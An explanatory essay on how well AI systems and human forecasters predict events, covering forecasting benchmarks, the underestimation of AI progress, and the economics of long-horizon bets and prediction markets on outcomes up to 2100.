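An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through a research process. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says that using one is much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive.

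Cassi AI built the system that topped the ForecastBench leaderboard in July 2026. The system breaks each question into smaller ones and writes search queries. It retrieves recent material and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models then make their own forecasts from what remains, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. Simpler systems instead take the average or median of the forecasts, which removes some of the random variation between them.

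As a last step, developers can recalibrate the system. If events it gave a 70% chance have happened 80% of the time, they can program it to report 80% instead. This works only while new questions resemble the old ones, which is also true of Le's slopes.

Adding more forecasters doesn't always improve a combined forecast. In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, the combined forecast from the ten best bots came within a fraction of a point of the professionals, but the combined forecast from all 274 was 12 points behind, evidently because the weaker bots added more error than information.

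### AI against skilled humans

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from July 2026. ForecastBench generates dataset questions automatically from statistics such as share prices and economic indicators, and takes market questions from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system then became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often require judgment about unusual events.

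On the overall leaderboard, the test for a difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a *p*-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The *p*-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Results on the questions so far don't distinguish any of these systems from the superforecasters, but that doesn't prove they are equally accurate.

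In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters had answered in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. The organisers used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering different questions in 2026. The company points to the Good Judgment Project's experiments, in which teams beat individuals. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

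Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. When researchers showed GPT-4.5, an older model, the current market price, its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with that price. The Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found that it did about as well as the market, but the system relied heavily on the market. An AI that mostly repeats prices could score well on questions that have a market, but it would be of little help with questions about 2100 that don't.

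The company's own evidence for human superiority is weaker. Before the US central bank cut rates in September 2025, its superforecasters held the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. On a single decision, forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, and a forecaster who habitually says 100% would incur an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score after one mistake.

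Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions. Its FutureEval programme compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score relative to the professionals for each season.

| Season | Bots' score per question relative to professionals |
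|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The points come from the logarithmic score. A gap of 20 means the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened, for example 61% instead of 50%. The summer gap of 0.26 corresponds to 50.13% instead of 50%. Its *p*-value was 0.935, so it is no evidence that the professionals were better. According to Metaculus, the uncertainty in spring ranged from the professionals leading by about five points to the bots leading by more than two.

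Professionals still took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. The Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone, was closer, with bots in first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he thought language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

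These tests are as short-range as the markets. Metaculus reports that all 297 scored questions in the spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026. A new system can appear on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard about ten days after it submits its forecasts, and on the main one after 50 days.

### Where the skill is untested

Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win the next election. He describes three other kinds of question and asks how much worse AI forecasters do on them.

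About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts told him that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters, and expected them to improve gradually. Many forecasts for the distant future are conditional, including the 0.3% estimate for a Dyson swarm, which assumes that AGI has arrived.

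Causal questions are harder still. In Alexander's example, an already bad economy might make the Democrats more likely to win an American election in 2026. The economy would then tend to be bad after a Democratic victory even if the victory did it no harm. Similarly, governments might slow AI development mainly after a serious accident, so the probability of a catastrophe given a slowdown could be high even if slowing down made everyone safer.

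An AI system could try to separate cause from coincidence by forecasting every combination of the relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. Nobody can rerun an American election to check the answer, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, in which they can load a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but expects the gaps between traditional, conditional and causal forecasts to be informative.

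His third kind of question is about AI itself. Human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated how fast it would progress. Systems that match skilled humans at forecasting elections and share prices may therefore still be poor at forecasting AI progress, which matters more than any other development for many forecasts about 2100.

### What carries over to 2100

Aggregation helps at any horizon, for a mathematical reason. If several people forecast the same event, then whatever happens,

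average Brier score of the individuals = Brier score of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

A variance can't be negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than its contributors do on average. The five people who said 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60% have a mean forecast of about 21% and a variance of 0.047. If the event happens, the individuals score 0.665 on average and the mean scores 0.618. If it doesn't, they score 0.093 on average and the mean scores 0.046. The advantage is 0.047 either way, so it can be calculated before the outcome is known. But the average may still be worse than the best individual forecast, and it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

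Explicit resolution criteria are as useful for forecasts about 2100 as for forecasts about next month, because averaging forecasts makes sense only if everyone has answered the same question.

Demonstrated calibration doesn't carry over to forecasts for 2100, because researchers have tested nothing like them. Methods that depend on it have the same limitation. For example, extremising with *a* = 2 would lower the forecast for a space elevator from 9% to about 1%, but the Good Judgment Project's statisticians could choose *a* only because they had hundreds of outcomes. Without outcomes for forecasts made 74 years ahead, nobody can say whether events given a 9% chance will happen 9%, 1% or 20% of the time.

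## Why was AI progress underestimated, and does that show whom to trust about 2100?

Forecasters who do well on elections and share prices have done badly on AI. Alexander calls the field "a forecasting anomaly" because the usual techniques seem to fail there. In the XPT, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, and they also gave much lower odds of human extinction from AI by 2100. Their error about progress doesn't necessarily mean they are wrong about extinction too.

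### The first XPT results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Several concerned AI, including four about results on difficult tests. Three of these results were scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The fourth came in July 2025, when AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the probabilities that each group gave these outcomes in 2022.

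| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each outcome less likely than not, but the experts' probabilities were two to four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts only if the outcomes were independent. They weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models probably raised all four results, so the evidence is closer to one surprise than to four.

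Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

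The groups of participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like ranking third from the bottom in a class of 100.

However, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that even this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Someone who always predicted no change would have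 missed the progress in AI and still scored better than most participants.

### Newer forecasts, the same error

Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from the end of 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

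That apparent jump of five years' progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems, as a comment on the post points out. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. Even so, the experts' forecast was clearly too low, since Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. One measure was METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work.

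| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

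Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders came closest, though they were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that something they expected within six months would take six to 18 months. Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how much people would pay for it, but they were right that it wouldn't have large effects on economic output or employment by now.

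Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have, so their answers from 2022 are not a reliable guide to what they think about AI now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20. The median superforecaster also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

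In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The institute's heading leaves out the condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Combining the two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. On the same condition, experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which makes the combined chance about 60% by then. These figures are rough because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

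### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest underestimate was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous questions, known as the Millennium Prize problems. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve an open problem of that rank in about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a median probability of 60% that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters still gave only 5% for that year.

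AI solved one in September 2026. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) suggests in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

A median of 2054 leaves room for much earlier dates, so the researchers' forecast was less wrong than a 28-year error suggests. The 5% forecast is harder to excuse, because the forecasters could see how good AI had become at mathematics and were predicting only a few months ahead. One such miss could be chance, but this one followed several others in the same direction.

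Hardly anyone predicted the result. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and its ability to come up with new ideas.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Not everyone underestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project compared its scenario *AI 2027* with events and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later raised this estimate to about 75% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and Todd cites a range of 70–90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. At 65%, it would happen around May 2028.

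These averages include both accurate and inaccurate predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions by category, which gave 58–66%, whereas averaging the individual predictions gave 75% and taking their median gave 84%. The forecasters should have expected a pace somewhat below 100%, because the scenario showed their most likely year rather than their median.

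Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), where only one of five settled predictions came true, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. Three of the failed predictions were for 2025: Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. The fourth came from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021.

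This seems to contradict Todd because the two measure different things. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. The ledger also covers "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most. Amodei's best-known forecast is still open. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that he expected AI to be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

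Some forecasters with no company to promote made fairly accurate predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives results for 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
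|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

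They did well on most of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. An earlier group also showed no tendency to underestimate the pace of progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach various milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found in 2023 that they had put six too early and six too late.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, questions whether forecasters should be predicting benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks AI completes inside the two companies. For the same models and at the same 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long.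 Naam also compares an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026 with internal figures that work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, but this comparison mixes different models, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer.

The internal figures may understate what AI can do. Naam lists "impossible tasks" among the objections to the argument. If more than a fifth of the requests inside a company can't be completed by anyone, perhaps because a file is missing, no AI can reach 80% success on them, however short they are. Naam also acknowledges that Anthropic, which has published less of this data, might be far ahead of the other two.

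Even if Naam is right about everyday work, forecasters still underestimated AI in some ways. The Millennium Prize problems weren't benchmark questions with known answers, and customers have paid more for AI than forecasters expected.

### Explanations for the misses

One explanation is that forecasters relied too heavily on base rates. Most trends don't suddenly speed up, so assuming they won't is usually right, as the success of the no-change rule shows. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* suggests how this may have affected forecasts of AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6.4–11% a year and experts by 5.7–19.5%, while Epoch AI's own estimate was 34–91%. Over six years, spending would less than double at 11% a year but grow between sixfold and 49-fold at Epoch AI's rates. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the XPT forecasts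 ran to 2050 and rapid growth in spending can't last that long. But anyone who expected spending to grow so slowly would naturally expect slow progress in AI.

Todd offers a more specific explanation. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's own forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. According to Williams, time horizons at 50% success had doubled every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. If they double every three and a half months, they grow almost 11-fold in a year. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time halfway between seven months and three and a half will expect them to grow only fivefold. After two years, the forecast will be too low by a factor of five.

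Splitting the difference was reasonable because the faster trend might have ended. It usually avoids a very large error, but it almost guarantees a moderate one.

Todd also misread the curves of benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, someone who adds two percentage points per period will expect 12% after four more periods, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 64%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, so scores often rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

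Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because they started from an outdated figure. The survey that Epoch AI analysed gave them a combined total of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part was four months old, and the true total was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose nearly fivefold in one year.

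The last explanation is that people distrust forecasts that sound strange. Williams defends a version of this distrust because "Crazy things rarely happen" and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This rule generally works well, but it depends on what a person finds extraordinary. In 2022, an AI winning Olympiad gold sounded like science fiction to many people, even though it only required an existing trend to continue a little further. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, thinks the most successful AI forecasters got their advantage simply by taking such trends seriously.

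Some of the experts Alexander talked to don't think there is an anomaly to explain. They have a point, because forecasts about AI tend to be wrong together. If ten benchmark questions all depend on whether progress speeds up this year, and the chance of that is 20%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a one in five chance of being too low on all ten. But the chance of this happening four years in a row is only about one in 600, so bad luck is a poor explanation for errors that, by Alexander's account, recur every year.

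### Why technology in general is overestimated

The PNAS study of a million forecasts found that forecasting platforms made the opposite error and overestimated the probability of technology events. Both findings can be true. Suppose a platform gives each of 1,000 technology events a 20% chance, and 100 of them concern AI abilities. If 40% of the AI events and 15% of the others happen, the total is 175, fewer than the 200 expected from the forecasts. The platform has then badly underestimated AI while overestimating technology overall.

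The kind of question probably matters as well. A product-launch question usually depends on one company keeping to its schedule, and companies are often late. A benchmark question is decided by the best result anyone achieves, so one fast developer is enough. Cheap hydrogen is more like the product launch, because it requires many things at once, including cheap electricity, cheap equipment and finished plants.

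If this explanation is right, the fact that forecasters underestimated AI progress is no reason to raise the odds of every technology by 2100. A space elevator depends on one enormous project that needs materials, money and political agreement, so it is more like hydrogen than an AI benchmark. Someone who thinks the published 9% estimate is too low needs to argue that AI will remove those obstacles, not just that AI has beaten expectations.

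### Does being right about AI make someone right about 2100?

Even if the AI misses made the experts more credible than the superforecasters about extinction, a weighted average of the two groups' forecasts could not exceed the experts' 3% for AI extinction. Weighting that 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally gives about 1.7%. Treating the four AI results as one surprise that makes the experts three times as credible raises the average to 2.3%. Treating them as independent, with the full factor of 65, raises it to almost 3%.

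Even this assumes that people who are right about the speed of AI are also more likely to be right about its dangers. In the follow-up to the XPT, both sides thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100 but disagreed about what would happen next, which benchmark scores don't measure. Faster progress might still strengthen the case for worry by leaving people less time to prepare, but that is a separate argument.

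Williams also distinguishes direction from speed. He thinks the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that superintelligence will arrive more slowly and change the world more gradually than the people predicting it expect. That would be a major disagreement in a forecast about 2030, but people who disagree about speed by a factor of three could still expect much the same technology by 2100.

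The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their views on risks by 2100. That is a reason not to use these scores to pick a side, but it doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant. The resolved questions also covered energy, carbon capture and weapons, and with only 38 of them, much of the difference between participants may be luck. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025 as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance.

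Nardo objects that skill at forecasting AI abilities need not extend to politics. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario now famous for its accuracy. It correctly predicted chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, AI agents, and companies earning enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. But it also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, and by Nardo's account most of its political and cultural predictions failed. *AI 2027* has a similar record so far. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it also predicted that China would bring its AI companies together under central control by mid-2026, which has not happened.

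Forecasters can't predict from benchmark trends whether the United States and China will cooperate on AI, or how voters will react if they lose their jobs. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey predicted benchmark scores well but public concern badly. An AI utopia or dictatorship by 2100 would depend on politics at least as much as on technology. Sempere (2023) similarly warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that superforecasters are an "imperfect fit for long-term questions".

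The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he hasn't, that will be almost no evidence in the superforecasters' favour, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

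## Can bets or early scores reward an honest forecast for 2100?

Few people who publish odds on 2100 will live to see whether they were right, so they lose little by being careless. If they bet on their forecasts, a bad one could lose them more money. Organisers can also score people much sooner, for example on how well they predict other forecasters' estimates or early signs of the event.

### The probability in a bet

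A bet implies a probability. Someone who risks $20 to win $80 must win 20% of the time to break even, because 20/(20 + 80) = 0.2. They should accept the bet only if they think their chance of winning is higher than that.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet made at these odds in August 2026 on whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, real US GDP per person would rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it would not. MacAskill's side expects to gain $30,000 if it thinks the chance is 30%, but to lose $30,000 if it secretly thinks the chance is 10%.

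Staking money therefore works somewhat like a proper scoring rule, since people who exaggerate expect to lose money. But a single bet shows only whether each person's estimate is above or below the break-even probability, so MacAskill might believe 25% or 95%. Some people also bet for publicity or to draw attention to a cause.

The five bettors wrote careful resolution criteria. They named the official statistics they would use and agreed to count only humans as people, even if the government someday included AI systems in the population. They also adjusted the stakes for inflation. But nobody is holding the money, so each side relies on the other's reputation. Reputation may be enough for a seven-year bet, but is much less likely to be enough for a 74-year one.

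### A dollar in 2100

The delay also makes the winnings worth less. At 4% interest, 5.5 cents invested today will grow to $1 by 2100, so a promise of $1 in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents now.

A real-money exchange issues contracts in pairs. The Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and the No contract pays $1 if it doesn't, so the exchange has to collect $1 from the two buyers together. If both contracts settle in 2100, the pair is worth only 5.5 cents today. Someone who gives the event a 30% chance would pay at most 1.6 cents for Yes and 3.8 cents for No. Even if one buyer were certain of Yes and the other certain of No, they would offer only 11 cents between them, 89 cents less than the exchange needs.

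In general, suppose the Yes buyer gives the event a probability of *q* and the No buyer gives it *q*′. At an interest rate of *r*, with *T* years to wait, they can both expect to profit only if

*q* − *q*′ > (1 + *r*)^*T* − 1

| Years until payment | Value today of $1, at 4% | Disagreement needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 cents | 4 percentage points |
| 10 | 68 cents | 48 percentage points |
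| 17 | 51 cents | 95 percentage points |
| 74 | 5.5 cents | No disagreement is large enough |

When a bet takes 18 years or more to settle, no two people disagree enough for both to expect a profit from it. A Yes contract that paid out as soon as a space elevator opened would be worth a little more than one that paid out in 2100, but the No buyer would still have to wait until 2100.

Waiting distorts prices at much shorter horizons too. In Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, a No contract cost about 96 cents for months. Gebele and Matthes (2026) explain in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that a trader who was sure of the answer would have earned only about 4.2% for locking up money for most of the year, so the price need not mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming. They treat a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for waiting. Among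 Polymarket contracts priced above 90 cents, those further from settlement were more underpriced, and correcting for the discount removed 48–88% of this pattern.

The interest traders forgo while waiting also helps explain why prices on distant events tend to be too close to 50%. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes the mechanism. Suppose Yes costs 20 cents. A trader who thinks it is worth 22 cents can expect a 10% return. A trader who thinks it is worth 18 cents must pay 80 cents for No and can expect only 2.5%. If a savings account pays 4% over the same period, the second trader stays away, and nobody pushes the price down.

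### Interest on stakes

Exchanges could remedy this by paying traders interest while they wait. Kalshi has offered 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, and Polymarket has offered 4% on selected markets. If a Yes and a No contract together earned the market interest rate until 2100, the pair would be worth its full $1 today, and people could again trade at prices close to the probabilities they believe.

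Maresca tested the idea in markets with language models as traders. The models received information about an event whose true probability Maresca knew, and they could put their money in the market or invest it elsewhere. Each row of the table covers 100 sessions.

| Time until payment | Interest on stakes | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in the market at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
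| Four days | No | 2.0 percentage points | 75% |
| Two years | No | 2.8 percentage points | 17% |
| Two years | Yes | 2.1 percentage points | 62% |

Interest brought most of the traders' money back into the markets. It could improve prices less, because their error was only 0.7 points larger at two years than at four days. An earlier study of a real exchange, Intrade, had found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run. Maresca suggests that much of that difference reflects real uncertainty about distant events. Having money tied up may also affect language models' trading less than people's, and two years is much shorter than the 74 years until 2100.

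Participation may matter more than the small improvement in price. Asterisk found that among markets lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but it found no clear relationship in shorter markets.

Polymarket has another way to free up traders' money when a question has several possible answers. For example, only one of Aaronson and Barak's five AI worlds can be the answer, so a trader with one No contract on each of four worlds will collect at least $3. Under Polymarket's conversion rule, the trader could exchange those four contracts immediately for $3 and a Yes contract on the fifth world. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no question such as the one about the space elevator.

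Neither remedy ensures that the exchange will last until 2100. Intrade closed in 2013, and Polymarket and Kalshi are both less than seven years old. Both can change their interest rates at any time, and Polymarket pays its reward from its own funds. Traders would also need heirs who knew about the contracts, and somebody would have to settle disputes over contract wording written 74 years earlier.

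Interest can't fix the value of the winnings, either. Suppose everyone gives an AI utopia a 30% chance, but expects a dollar to be worth only a tenth as much there because almost everything is free. The fair price *p* of a Yes contract balances what a buyer expects to gain against what they expect to lose:

0.3 × 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.7 × *p*

The price works out to about 4 cents, so a market could show 4% even if every trader believed the probability was 30%. A Yes contract on human extinction would be worth nothing, however likely traders thought extinction was, because no one would be alive to collect.

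### Betting on the end of the world

People who disagree about extinction can still bet if the optimist pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If either man dies, his heirs take his place, though Yudkowsky's heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

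Yudkowsky stands to gain $100 or lose $100, which looks like a bet at 50%. But he also has the use of Caplan's money for 13 years, so the break-even probability depends on the interest rate. If the real rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is *r*, the bet breaks even when

100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³

| Real interest rate | Chance of doom at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
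| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Caplan calls his bet with Yudkowsky mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. At higher rates, he could have doubled his money without betting. Someone with high-interest credit-card debt might sensibly take Yudkowsky's side without expecting doom.

That bet is still running, and Caplan (2026) announced a second one in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the same date in 2030. Interest matters much less because the wait is under four years. At a real interest rate of 2%, the bet breaks even if the world has about a 46% chance of ending by then.

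Colbourn had already accepted €10,000 in a similar bet on whether AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* quotes him as putting the probability of doom at about 90% once artificial general intelligence exists, which he expected within five years. The other bettor put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. When two people's estimates are this far apart, almost any odds suit both of them, so the odds they choose are weak evidence of what either believes.

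Paying in advance works less well for 2100. At a real rate of 2%, $100 grows to about $433 in 74 years, so a pessimist who took $100 today would have to promise more than that for the optimist to come out ahead of an ordinary investment. The pessimist's grandchildren would probably have to pay, and they might never have agreed with the forecast.

### Long Bets

Long Bets, a service run by the non-profit Long Now Foundation, avoids the problem of unpaid debts by collecting the stakes at the start, so nobody has to find a bettor's heirs or persuade them to pay. Under *The Rules of Long Bets*, each side pays at least $200, which the foundation invests and eventually gives to a charity.

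Some bets over fairly long periods have already been settled. In 2002 the science writer John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces of nature (Long Now Foundation, *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, 2020). Nobody had, so Horgan won.

*Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) points out that both sides must stake the same amount, so every bet looks as if it were made at 50%. The foundation also keeps half of the investment growth. *Long Term Bets* estimates that this amounts to a 41% fee over 30 years, assuming 2% inflation and a 4% real return.

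Someone who only wants to help their favourite charity could invest the stake for it instead. If money grows by a factor of *G* over the period, each dollar invested that way becomes *G* dollars. A dollar staked on Long Bets becomes 1 + *G* dollars if the bettor wins, counting the opponent's dollar and the foundation's share, and nothing for that charity if the bettor loses. The bet is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above

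*G* / (1 + *G*)

At 4% growth, each bettor would need to be at least 74% sure of winning a 27-year bet, and at least 95% sure of winning one that ends in 2100. Two people would have to be that sure of opposite outcomes, which would exclude almost everyone with moderate odds.

The first Long Bet lasts 27 years. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is the computer. According to Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1*, the $20,000 at stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

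The rules, set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing each of four candidates, one computer and three humans. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans. A three-person committee that includes Kapor and Kurzweil runs the test. If either of them is unavailable, the foundation can appoint someone who represents his views.

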